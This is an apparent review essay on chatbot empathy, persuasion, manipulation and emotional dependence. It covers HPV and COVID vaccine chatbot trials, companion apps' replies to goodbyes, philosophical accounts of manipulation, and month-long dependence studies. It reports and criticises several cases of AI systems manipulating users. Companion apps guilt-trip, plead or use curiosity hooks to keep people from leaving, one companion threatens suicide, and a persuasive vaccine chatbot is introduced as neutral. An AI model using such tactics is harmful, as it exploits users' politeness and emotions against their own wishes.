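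- **The difficulty moves the speaker.** The words don't say this, but people usually say them to convey it. Coming from a model, this is the claim most likely to mislead.

The sentence is therefore defensible if it means "I have understood that this is hard", but misleading if it means "I feel for you". Most users seem to make this distinction themselves. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), participants thought AI understood them, expressed empathy and helped, but didn't share their feelings or care about them. These perceived qualities still affected how much they disclosed to the chatbot and trusted it, so empathic wording can influence people who hold no false beliefs about it.

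Rogers's condition of congruence would rule out a counselor who professed a sorrow they didn't feel, and a developer can apply the same standard by having the model talk about the user instead of itself. The examples below are invented:

| Wording to avoid | What it implies about the model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| "I hear how hard this is." | It knows what this feels like | "You've been up with him every night, and you're worn out." |
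| "I'm so sorry you lost your job." | It feels sorrow | "Eleven years there, and they told you by email." |
| "I know exactly how you feel." | It has been through something similar | "Is the waiting harder than bad news would be?" |
| "I'll always be here for you." | It is loyal, and the service will never close | "You can come back to this conversation later. Who else knows about it?" |

The alternatives are harder to produce by formula because each depends on something the person has said. They also leave out the shared feeling and care that people discount most when they know a machine is replying. Some users may find them cold, though, and none of these experiments compared the two kinds of wording. A comparison would need to keep the facts, length and label the same and change only the model's claims about itself.

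Telling people that a chatbot is an AI is honest, but it probably can't replace careful wording. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,800 people discussed a real dispute with a chatbot instructed to treat their behavior as justified. Some saw no label, some saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", and others saw warnings about flattery. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot without reducing its influence on them.

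## Vaccine chatbots: whether listening makes persuasion stronger

Most of the chatbots described so far helped people do something they already half wanted, such as giving up cigarettes. But a health agency that runs a vaccine chatbot wants a particular outcome, which the parent using it may not want at all. Many canvassers and counselors believe that people who feel listened to become less defensive and easier to persuade. If they are right, active listening would give considerable power to whoever writes a chatbot's instructions.

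### Two chatbots against official reading material

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Each had a child who was old enough for the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine but, as far as the parent knew, had not received it. HPV can cause cervical and throat cancer. Parents rated how likely they were to have the child vaccinated within a year, from 0 to 100, and the average at the start was 27.

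The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One group received no message. Another spent at least three minutes reading their own government's material on the vaccine. The other two spent at least three minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-4o and instructed to acknowledge the parent's concerns, correct mistaken beliefs and persuade the parent to vaccinate. The chatbot also received the parent's main reason for hesitating. The "default" version wrote as GPT-4o normally does, at length and often in lists. The "conversational" version had to sound informal and keep each reply to three sentences.

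Parents did not see these instructions. An earlier preprint covering 930 of the parents, *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), reproduces the screen that introduced the chat. On it, parents read that the purpose was to see how humans and AI discuss complicated topics, and that they should remember that "AI is neutral and nonjudgmental". The chatbot was not neutral, because it had been instructed to persuade them.

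All three kinds of message raised parents' intentions, and the reading material raised them most. The table combines the journal's results with figures from ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026), a medical news summary. The points for the two chatbots are calculated from the other figures.

| Group | Words shown to each parent | Gain over no message | *d* |
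|---|---|---|---|
| Official reading material | 589–680 | 13.5 points | 0.53 |
| Default chatbot | 821 on average | About 12 points | 0.48 |
| Conversational chatbot | 373 on average | About 8 points | 0.33 |

The difference between the default chatbot and the reading material could easily be due to chance. The conversational chatbot did clearly worse than the reading material, by about 5 points. Its short, friendly replies may have left out too much information.

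### What *d* measures

Cohen's *d* expresses a difference between two groups in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare results from different scales:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores are spread around the average. For the reading material, it is about 25 points (13.5 ÷ 0.53). If two parents start out equally willing to vaccinate and only one reads the material, a *d* of 0.53 means that the one who read it will end up more willing about 65 times in 100, assuming scores follow a bell curve. With no effect, it would be 50 times in 100.

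The result depends on which standard deviation goes into the formula. In the preprint, Sehgal and colleagues used the spread that remained after accounting for how willing each parent had been at the start, which was 23.4 points. The full spread among parents was 34.9. The preprint's gain of 12.3 points from reading can therefore give two values:

- 12.3 ÷ 23.4 = 0.52
- 12.3 ÷ 34.9 = 0.35

Both calculations are legitimate, but by the usual convention the first effect is medium and the second is closer to small. Anyone comparing *d* across trials needs to check which spread the researchers used.

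The same problem affects comparisons over time. ReachMD reports that the reading material still had an effect of 5.9 points (*d* = 0.17) after 45 days. Those figures imply a standard deviation of about 35 points, so the drop in *d* from 0.53 to 0.17 makes the decline look steeper than it was. Measured in points, the reading material kept just over 40% of its original effect.

### From intention to vaccination

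Neither chatbot had a detectable effect on intentions after 45 days. In the preprint, neither still had an effect after 15 days, but ReachMD reports a small one for the conversational chatbot (*d* = 0.11, compared with 0.18 for reading). The larger sample in the journal version may explain the difference. An effect of 0.11 would have little practical value.

No group reported more vaccinations than the parents who received no message, but the data don't rule out a benefit. In the preprint, the default chatbot's estimated effect on vaccinations after 45 days was 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2, which is compatible with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about 7 points.

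A benefit of that size is plausible, because a trial in Chinese schools found one. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, 2025), parents had access to a chatbot for two weeks. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine reports that 7.1 percent of daughters in the chatbot group had the vaccine or an appointment for it, compared with 1.8 percent in a group that received routine health promotion. Almost half of the parents with the chatbot also consulted a health professional, compared with 18 percent of the others. Being able to ask questions for two weeks may be more effective than three minutes of argument. But the Chinese trial counted appointments as well as vaccinations. It also didn't give the other parents an equal amount of good reading material, so it doesn't show that the conversation itself helped.

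The comparison in the HPV trial may have unfairly favored the reading material. In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026), Sehgal doubts that all hesitant parents would choose to spend three minutes on a government web page. Parents spent 70 seconds longer with the default chatbot than with the reading material, which suggests they found it easier to keep going. But fewer parents completed the chatbot sessions, and if those who quit were mainly annoyed parents, the results make the chatbots look more effective than they were.

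### Listening in the transcripts

The chatbots often used language that sounds like listening. Sehgal and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rate the chatbots' sentences in 449 conversations for 23 persuasion strategies. Active listening was the second most common, after giving evidence. The model also rated each conversation for five MI techniques, and the researchers describe overall adherence to MI as high.

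They did not check these ratings against human coders, and one of the sample conversations gives reason to doubt them. The default chatbot asked what concerns the parent had, then gave a paragraph about the vaccine's safety without waiting for an answer. When the parent remarked that they had thought schools gave the vaccine, it replied, "That's a great question!", although the parent had not asked one. It also mentioned "many parents I've spoken with", which a reader could take as a claim to experience it did not have. A trained MI coder would probably not have rated this conversation highly.

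The researchers then looked at which techniques went with higher intentions after the chat, taking parents' starting intentions into account:

| One step higher on the rating scale | Associated difference in intention |
|---|---|
| Affirmation | 10.2 points higher |
| Sharing knowledge, with questions before and after | 7.8 points higher |
| Reflective listening | 4.1 points lower (not significant) |

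In a separate analysis of the 23 strategies, active listening, empathy and evidence were all associated with lower intentions to vaccinate. This doesn't show that empathy puts parents off, because a parent's attitude can determine which technique the chatbot uses. A parent who writes that a cousin fell ill after a vaccination will get sympathy and safety data, while one who writes that they are nearly persuaded will get praise for looking into it. The association could therefore appear even if the technique had no effect on the parent's attitude. Adjusting for starting intentions doesn't solve this problem, because parents had typically rated those two weeks before the chat, and their views could change during it.

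The second analysis also gave its largest positive weight to personal stories, which the chatbots almost never told. This suggests that its individual results are unstable. Sehgal and colleagues call the associations purely correlational and recommend experiments that vary one strategy at a time.

Random assignment does support the conclusion that seeming more empathetic was not enough to make the default chatbot more persuasive than a web page. Parents rated the chatbot as slightly more empathetic than the reading material (by 0.24 on a five-point scale) but less effective as a message, and it was no better at raising their intentions to vaccinate.

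### Five weeks of MI about COVID-19 vaccines

The chatbots in the HPV trial were instructed to persuade, and the researchers looked for MI afterwards. In *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, Li, Li and colleagues designed their assistant to use MI. They recruited 177 adults in Hong Kong who had either refused COVID-19 vaccines or accepted them only because a government, school or employer required it. Nearly four fifths had already had three doses, so most were deciding whether to have another.

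Over five weeks, one group worked through five online lessons, each followed by a conversation with a chatbot called Auricle. It took them through the four MI processes and asked how important vaccination was to them and how ready they felt. The other group received weekly WhatsApp links to government websites. The results immediately afterwards were mixed:

| Measure | Lessons and chatbot | Links only | Difference |
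|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine attitudes (10 to 50, higher means less hesitant) | 31.9 | 31.2 | 0.7 (not significant) |
| Readiness for a vaccine (0 to 10) | 4.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 (*d* = 0.52, p = .048) |
| Trust in the government's vaccine information (0 to 100) | 55.6 | 44.1 | 11.5 (*d* = 0.54, p = .049) |

The trial failed on its primary outcome, hesitancy. The gains in readiness and trust are less secure than their *d* values suggest, because both only just reached significance and neither was significant three or six months later.

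Li and colleagues add to the uncertainty by removing "the 30% top outliers of the outcomes" without making clear which scores this covered. Removing extreme scores narrows the spread, which raises *d* even if the difference between the groups stays the same. For trust, the published *d* implies a standard deviation of about 21 points, but the standard deviation at the start of the trial was 26.8. Dividing the 11.5-point difference between the groups by 26.8 would give a *d* of 0.43. The researchers say that an analysis limited to people with complete data supports their findings, but it addresses missing answers and not necessarily removed ones.

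MI may have had little to do with the rise in trust. The researchers think the fifth lesson, which covered the Hong Kong government's efforts during the pandemic, could account for it. The same government funded the study. In interviews, some users said that Auricle made them think harder about their decision, but one found the conversations too long and repetitive. Others still saw no need for another dose now that the pandemic had eased. One would consider vaccination only if the government required it for entering public places. This may explain why people reported being readier for a vaccine without becoming less hesitant about it.

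### Listening and storytelling, tested separately

Neither vaccine trial can say what listening contributed, because the researchers never varied it on its own. Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, did so in an experiment between humans. Professional canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorized immigration. The researchers randomized two things independently: whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant, and whether the canvasser listened to the participant's opinions attentively and without judgment. This produced four kinds of conversation:

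| | High-quality listening | No high-quality listening |
|---|---|---|
| **Persuasive story** | A | B |
| **No story** | C | D |

The effect of the story is A − C with listening and B − D without it. If listening makes persuasion stronger, the first difference should be larger than the second:

Extra persuasion from listening = (A − C) − (B − D)

The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and the changes were still there five weeks later. But it worked just as well without high-quality listening. Listening improved participants' opinion of the canvassers and made them think more about what they heard. It was supposed to persuade partly through these two effects, but they didn't lead to more persuasion, possibly because people who think harder about an argument also find more objections to it.

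With about 370 people in each group, the estimate of the extra persuasion has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, or less if the researchers adjusted for people's earlier attitudes. That is precise enough to make a large benefit unlikely, but the experiment could still have missed a small one.

The canvassers listened without trying to draw out change talk, so the experiment tests the relational part of MI more than the technical part. Its result fits the meta-analysis by Magill and colleagues, in which counselors' empathy did not predict whether clients changed. To test the technical part as directly, researchers could have a chatbot reflect parents' own reasons for vaccinating in one group and reflect all their remarks evenly in another.

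### Facts against deep canvassing

Experiments on political persuasion by LLMs have been large enough to compare many styles. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models instructed to change their minds on a political issue. The researchers randomly assigned one of eight strategies to the model in each conversation. The simplest was just to be as persuasive as possible. Another was deep canvassing, in which canvassers ask people about their own experiences, listen without judging and exchange personal stories.

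Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. It moved people's agreement by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. Deep canvassing did significantly worse than the simple instruction.

This doesn't show that listening repels people. A model that uses its replies to ask questions has less room for arguments, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Deep canvassing also suits humans better, since a model has no personal experiences to share. To isolate the effect of listening, the experiment would have had to add listening to the factual strategy without reducing the number of facts.

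In the same experiments, talking with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. In the HPV trial, reading did at least as well as chatting, but the official material was about three times as long as GPT-4o's message. A chatbot may beat a short message mainly because a conversation can cover more.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this explanation more directly. They compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers, and AI beat every group. They then restricted the AI in one condition to replies of about 50 words, sent at the speed of a human typist:

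| | Unrestricted AI | AI at human length and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims per conversation | About 37 | About 12 |
| Lead over debaters who had trained against the AI | 4.1 points | 0.0 points |

The restriction cut both length and speed, so it can't show which mattered more. But the AI lost its entire lead, which suggests that its advantage came from how much it could say. The three-sentence limit on the HPV trial's conversational chatbot may have made it less persuasive in the same way.

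In 71 percent of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. This is weaker evidence about listening than a randomized comparison would be, because the persuaders chose their own approach, and it also groups listening with storytelling.

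People also felt less understood by the restricted AI, by 6.8 points out of 100, although they found it more humanlike. This may be because short replies leave less space to respond to what someone has said, or because people who found an AI's arguments convincing rated it higher on everything. Either way, an AI can make people feel understood while mostly giving them information, and a developer who shortens its replies to make it seem like a better listener may make it seem like a worse one.

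Relying on large numbers of facts is risky because some may be wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. In the 2026 experiments, people's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (r = .05). A clinician checked 50 of the HPV chatbots' replies that were rated high on evidence, however, and found no errors. A health agency would still be wise to worry more about a chatbot's accuracy than about how often it reflects back what people say.

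### Liking, trust and later conversations

The evidence that listening improves how people see the listener is much stronger than the evidence that it changes their minds. Roni Porat, one of the researchers on the canvassing experiment, makes the same distinction in *Listening Builds Trust, But Stories Change Minds*. For a health service, better relations may be enough reason for a chatbot to listen, because a parent who leaves the conversation unconvinced but on good terms may be more willing to ask a nurse about the vaccine next year.

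Liking and trust could also make persuasion more effective in ways these experiments would miss. The researchers paid participants, and the HPV trial required at least three minutes of attention. Outside a study, a skeptical parent can close the window after the first sentence. Listening might keep that parent reading long enough to reach the facts, even if it doesn't make the facts more persuasive.

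Listening might also bring people back to a chatbot. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They suggest that the AI's real-world influence may therefore depend on how often people talk to it. A chatbot that people like could have more influence over a year than a more persuasive one that they use once. None of these experiments compared a persuasive chatbot that listened well with one that did not over repeated conversations, so nobody yet knows how large this indirect effect is.

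## Companion apps that resist a goodbye, and what makes influence manipulative

People may return to a chatbot because it listens well, but a company can also keep them there by making it awkward to leave. In 2025, researchers at Harvard Business School reported that companion apps often respond to a goodbye by making the user feel guilty, pleading or promising something interesting. Most people would call this manipulative, but explaining exactly why is harder. The explanation matters for MI too, because an MI counselor also steers people, usually without telling them.

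### How six apps answered a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections, between 12 and 23 percent of conversations contained a goodbye, and the share could exceed half among very long ones. A user who says goodbye instead of just closing the window gives the app a chance to respond.

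The researchers then tested six apps 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four rounds of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers read the replies and agreed on nearly all of them. They classified 59 percent of replies as manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai and 13.5 percent on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced no manipulative replies. The study's headline figure of 37 percent is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31 percent.

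| Tactic | Example or description | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 16% |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not sent it | 3% |

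The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies used several tactics. The most common tactic is also the mildest, since a friend might say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. But even if we exclude every reply that used it, about a quarter of the five apps' replies still count as manipulative.

Nobody outside the companies knows why the apps reply like this. De Freitas and colleagues suspect a commercial motive, since longer sessions can bring in more money, but they acknowledge it could come from developers' instructions or emerge from training. Advertising doesn't explain the pattern very well. Chai carried ads and had the lowest rate of the five apps, while Replika had no ads and more than twice Chai's rate. On Character.ai, users create the characters, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will probably object to a goodbye whatever the company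 intended.

### How much longer people stayed

To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. The participants then sent a goodbye and received one of six replies, five of them based on replies from the apps. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange containing one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table combines the two experiments:

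| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply. The most effective was a curiosity hook, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reported that such tactics raised engagement after a goodbye by up to 14-fold. That figure is so high mainly because people who got the neutral reply hardly wrote anything. The curiosity hook added less than 90 seconds and three or four messages of about five words each.

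The researchers also paid the participants and told them to say goodbye, so the participants had not chosen to leave. Someone with a bus to catch might ignore the hook, but someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find it much harder to ignore. The experiment doesn't show which is more typical.

A third experiment, with 1,160 people, casts doubt on the defense that people stay because they are enjoying themselves. The curiosity hook raised curiosity but not enjoyment, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Politeness also played a part. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations from the first experiment in which people had replied to one of the manipulative messages. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, yet 43 percent were courteous about it. For example, after the chatbot "grabbed" one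 person by the arm, they suggested talking again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

Pleading and restraint made people much more inclined to quit the app, but the curiosity hook did not. A company that tracked only session length and cancellations would therefore have a strong incentive to use the hook. The ratings measure immediate reactions to a fictional exchange, so they don't show whether real users resent an app weeks later. The neutral reply in that experiment was also rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have made the hook look better by comparison.

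### What users of companions describe

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom agreed to share parts of their chats. One woman's companion threatened to kill itself when she tried to break up with it. She had chosen a user-made character based on a mentally ill man in a book, so the threat may have come from the character's description. Another woman had decided to delete her companion after an exam, but its farewell "made me second-guess everything".

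A third participant used ChatGPT as his companion. When he wrote that he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. An active listener would have reflected his tiredness, but this reply turned the conversation to the chatbot's supposed needs, and he responded by asking what was worrying it.

Chen and Hiniker call designs like these relationship-based deceptive patterns, which exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships to benefit the product at the user's expense. The study can't show how common these patterns are, because the researchers recruited on social media and approached some people who had already posted about their experiences. But it suggests that the behavior isn't limited to goodbyes or to apps sold as companions.

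The follow-up questions that participants described as constant are harder to judge. Chen and Hiniker count them as coaxing. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of about 47,000 turns of real conversation, found that Replika consistently answered vulnerable users with questions and reassurance that it was there, while GPT-4.1 tended to give advice. An MI coder would credit many such questions. The same question can help someone think or merely keep them typing, and counting questions can't distinguish the two. A better check is what the chatbot does once the person wants to stop.

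### Three accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) surveys the many definitions of manipulation that philosophers have proposed. Three are especially useful for judging chatbots.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This captures part of what is wrong with the curiosity hook, because the user sees the message but not the reason for it. However, nagging and guilt trips such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" are manipulative too, and they are hard to miss. Readers in De Freitas's experiment seem to have noticed even the curiosity hook, since they rated it as significantly more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they don't seem to have minded it very much. Yet De Freitas says in an interview with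 Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at detecting this tactic.

The definition of manipulation as **influence that bypasses reason** is either too narrow or too broad. Read literally, it covers little besides hypnosis and subliminal advertising, and the people who told Jessie again that they were leaving could clearly still think. If it includes any influence that isn't a rational argument, it also covers dressing well for a job interview. The philosopher Moti Gorin has a more useful version, in which manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons even though the target goes on reasoning. "I need you" would be a good reason to stay if it came from a lonely friend. There is no good evidence that a companion app suffers when someone logs off, so the user is responding sensibly to a reason that probably doesn't exist.

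**Influence that exploits a weakness.** Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that manipulation works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, which covers both the hidden tactics and the obvious ones. It is hard to decide what counts as a weakness, because politeness and curiosity are usually good qualities, and a counselor who mentions a client's daughter is also appealing to a strong feeling. The difference is whether the feeling bears on the decision. Wanting to be awake at breakfast with your daughter is a reason to drink less, while not wanting to be rude to software is a poor reason to go to bed late.

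None of the three works alone, and some philosophers doubt that any definition could cover every case. For chatbots, it is enough to combine them and call influence manipulative if it works by staying hidden or by bypassing a person's judgment, for example by exploiting a weakness or supplying a false reason.

Under this definition, manipulation doesn't have to be planned. Suppose a company tests 50 replies to a goodbye and automatically keeps the one that produces the longest sessions. That reply could be a guilt trip that no employee wrote or approved. The philosopher Michael Klenk treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer doesn't care whether the method shows people real reasons. On his view, the company is responsible because it looked only at session length. This seems right, since otherwise a company could avoid blame by never reading its chatbot's messages.

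### Whether MI is manipulative

A critic might argue against MI as follows:

1. The counselor chooses which of the client's remarks to reflect, and favors those that support change.
2. Hearing and expanding on these remarks, clients persuade themselves.
3. They don't notice that the counselor's choices led them there.
4. Influence that people don't notice is manipulation.
5. MI is therefore manipulative.

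Miller (1994) wrote *Motivational interviewing* to start a discussion about the ethics of trying to motivate people. He writes that the question of motivation typically comes up when a therapist sees a need for change and the client does not. The therapist may therefore be steering toward a goal that the client hasn't accepted.

Every reflection leaves something out, so a counselor can't avoid influencing the client. But a counselor who deliberately favors one side still needs a reason for doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to make a similar point about nudges, which are subtle changes in how a choice is presented. Jones can't help bumping into people on a crowded subway train, but that doesn't entitle Jones to push a rival for the same job out of the door.

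The best reason to steer a client toward a change is that the client has asked for help with it. Miller and Rollnick advise against steering when the counselor has a personal stake in the outcome, and their advice is stronger when the stake is larger. A counselor who earns a fee for each person who enters a clinic shouldn't use MI to steer people into it. When nothing justifies favoring either side, such as when someone is deciding whether to have a child, Miller and Rollnick recommend deliberate neutrality, which means exploring both options with equal care. A pros-and-cons exercise is suitable here.

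The second premise is partly true, though the effect is smaller than the critic assumes. Magill and colleagues found only weak links between a counselor's technique, what clients say and what they later do. But a weak technique can still be manipulative. It matters more whether the reasons for change are the client's own. AIPC's *Motivational interviewing*, a guide from a counselor training institute, says MI differs from coercive methods because it supports change in line with the person's own values. This holds only if the counselor reports those values accurately. MIBot supplied a motive instead of drawing one out when it credited a smoker with "excitement" about redecorating that the smoker had never expressed.

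A client may also be content with things as they are, which leaves the counselor no change talk to reflect. In *MI and Psychotherapy*, Miller (2012) explains that he originally intended MI for one specific problem, ambivalence about change. The counselor can still offer a contented client information, with permission, but should then argue openly and not present the conclusion as the client's own.

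The third premise is often true in practice, but MI doesn't depend on it. A counselor could begin by saying, "You told me you want to cut down, so I'll ask more about that than about what you enjoy. Stop me if I'm getting it wrong." MI would probably work about as well after this explanation, because the client's reasons would be just as good. By contrast, few people would stay for the curiosity hook if they were told that the app had nothing in particular to tell them and that the company wanted them to stay.

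Influence that still works after people are told about it can still be harmful. Guilt trips can work on people who know what is happening, and in the warning-label experiment described earlier, telling people about flattery did not reduce a chatbot's influence on them. Disclosure shows whether a method relies on secrecy, but not whether it gives people good reasons.

The fourth premise is false as stated. A good teacher orders questions to lead students to an answer, and few students notice the order. This isn't manipulation, because the students can check the answer themselves. A client who says "I'm useless until ten" can likewise judge whether that is true and whether it matters. The objection therefore doesn't hold for MI in general but does hold for some uses of it, particularly those where the goal is someone else's or the reflections distort what the client said.

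### Four cases

Whether a chatbot's influence is acceptable or manipulative depends on whether the person agreed to the goal, whether they know what the chatbot is trying to do, whose interest the influence serves, and whether they can leave easily.

| Case | Agreed goal | Disclosure | Interest served | Ease of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smoker who asked for help | Yes | Yes, if the chatbot explains its approach | Mainly the smoker's | Easy |
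| A parent who doesn't know a vaccine chatbot's aim | No | No | The child's and the public's | Easy outside a study |
| A shopper steered toward a subscription | No | Usually not | Mainly the seller's | Depends on how easy it is to cancel |
| A user saying goodbye to a companion | No, the user wants to go | No | Mainly the company's | The reply makes it harder |

In the smoker's case, the chatbot can acceptably favor one side because the smoker chose it. But that agreement can lapse. If the smoker decides halfway through that this is the wrong month to quit, the chatbot may ask about the decision but shouldn't keep reflecting back the smoker's earlier remarks as if nothing had changed.

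The parent's case is harder to judge. The HPV trial presented its persuasive chatbot to parents as neutral. The vaccine protects children, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people think that manipulating someone for their own good can still be wrong. Parents who believe a source is neutral will also check its claims less carefully than they would check an advocate's. Researchers may sometimes need to withhold the purpose of an experiment, but a health agency offering the same chatbot to the public could open with "I'm here to explain why doctors recommend this vaccine". If the agency called the chatbot neutral instead, it would be manipulating parents.

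The shopper's case shows how MI skills can serve a seller. Someone buying a bag of coffee mentions that they hate running out and that money is tight. The chatbot, which is selling a subscription, reflects the first remark, ignores the second and asks how it would feel never to run out again. Each reply could seem like good listening, but the seller has the kind of stake in the shopper's decision that Miller and Rollnick warn about. Selling a subscription isn't manipulative in itself. If the chatbot said that the subscription saves money only for people who drink two bags a month, the shopper could work out whether it was worth having.

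The goodbye is the clearest case of manipulation, because the user has just said they want to leave and the chatbot uses invented needs or withheld information to keep them. A working exit button doesn't excuse this, because the reply is meant to stop people from pressing it. Disclosure laws may not help much. According to Karpas, most of the chatbot bills in US states concentrate on transparency, such as regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, says very few users are unaware of this. The reminders also wouldn't explain why Jessie claims to have "one more thing" to say when a user tries to leave.

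A chatbot should normally answer a goodbye with a goodbye. One exception is when the person has been talking about suicide, because a cheerful "take care" could be dangerous. The chatbot should then ask whether they are safe and tell them how to reach a crisis line. This also delays their leaving, but for their sake, and the chatbot can tell them why it is asking.

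## Month-long trials of emotional dependence on chatbots

A single message from a companion app can delay a goodbye by a minute or so, but finding out whether daily users come to need a chatbot takes much longer. Two research groups have followed large numbers of people through four weeks of regular conversation with chatbots. One group is from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, and the other is from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Both randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot, but neither tested motivational interviewing.

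Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults before the Oxford trial. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 percent did so every day. Most of these users had turned to a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a similar share among adults who use generative AI, and almost half among those in severe psychological distress. Kirk's figure is more surprising because it includes people who never use AI. However, his team recruited through Prolific, whose paid participants probably use AI more than most people.

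### What counts as dependence

Emotional dependence on a chatbot means relying on it for emotional needs in a way that the person finds hard to reduce and that harms other parts of life. The four invented people below all spend half an hour with a chatbot every evening. They differ in how they react when it goes offline for a week:

| Person | During the week without it | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A translator who checks idioms with it | Works more slowly and uses a dictionary | Reliance on a useful tool |
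| A student who likes discussing TV shows with it | Finds something else to do | Frequent use |
| A widower who has given it a name | Misses it, and visits his sister as usual | Attachment |
| A woman who has tried three times to cut down and no longer calls her friends | Can't sleep, and spends her evenings looking for a replacement | Emotional dependence |

Time spent with a chatbot doesn't show how much someone relies on it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that people with similar amounts of use can be enjoying it casually, seeking extra reassurance or relying on it as a central way to cope with distress.

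The widower is the hardest to classify, because missing something looks like withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* treats distress after suddenly losing a supportive chatbot as expected, much like grief. It lists the features that would make compulsive use resemble an addiction: preoccupation, loss of control, tolerance (needing more to get the same effect), withdrawal, and continued use despite harm. The widower shows at most one of these features, withdrawal.

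Questionnaires often blur these distinctions. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, some researchers adapt scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction to AI, while others write their own. Scales based on symptoms such as craving may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence, so the translator could get a worrying score. Scales about the relationship may pick up strong attachment without any sign of dependence, as in the widower's case. Definitions also vary. One study in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes a feeling of "incompleteness" when people can't reach an AI system, which many people also feel about their phones.

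### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, gave 981 people a version of ChatGPT for four weeks. They varied how it communicated and what people were supposed to talk about, which made nine groups of about 109 people each:

| | Open-ended conversation | Non-personal topics | Personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
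| **Text** | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
| **Neutral voice** | Group 4 | Group 5 | Group 6 |
| **Engaging voice** | Group 7 | Group 8 | Group 9 |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of voice, and comparing the columns shows the effect of topic. The researchers measured loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Measuring the last two separately was sensible, since someone can overuse a chatbot without depending on it emotionally.

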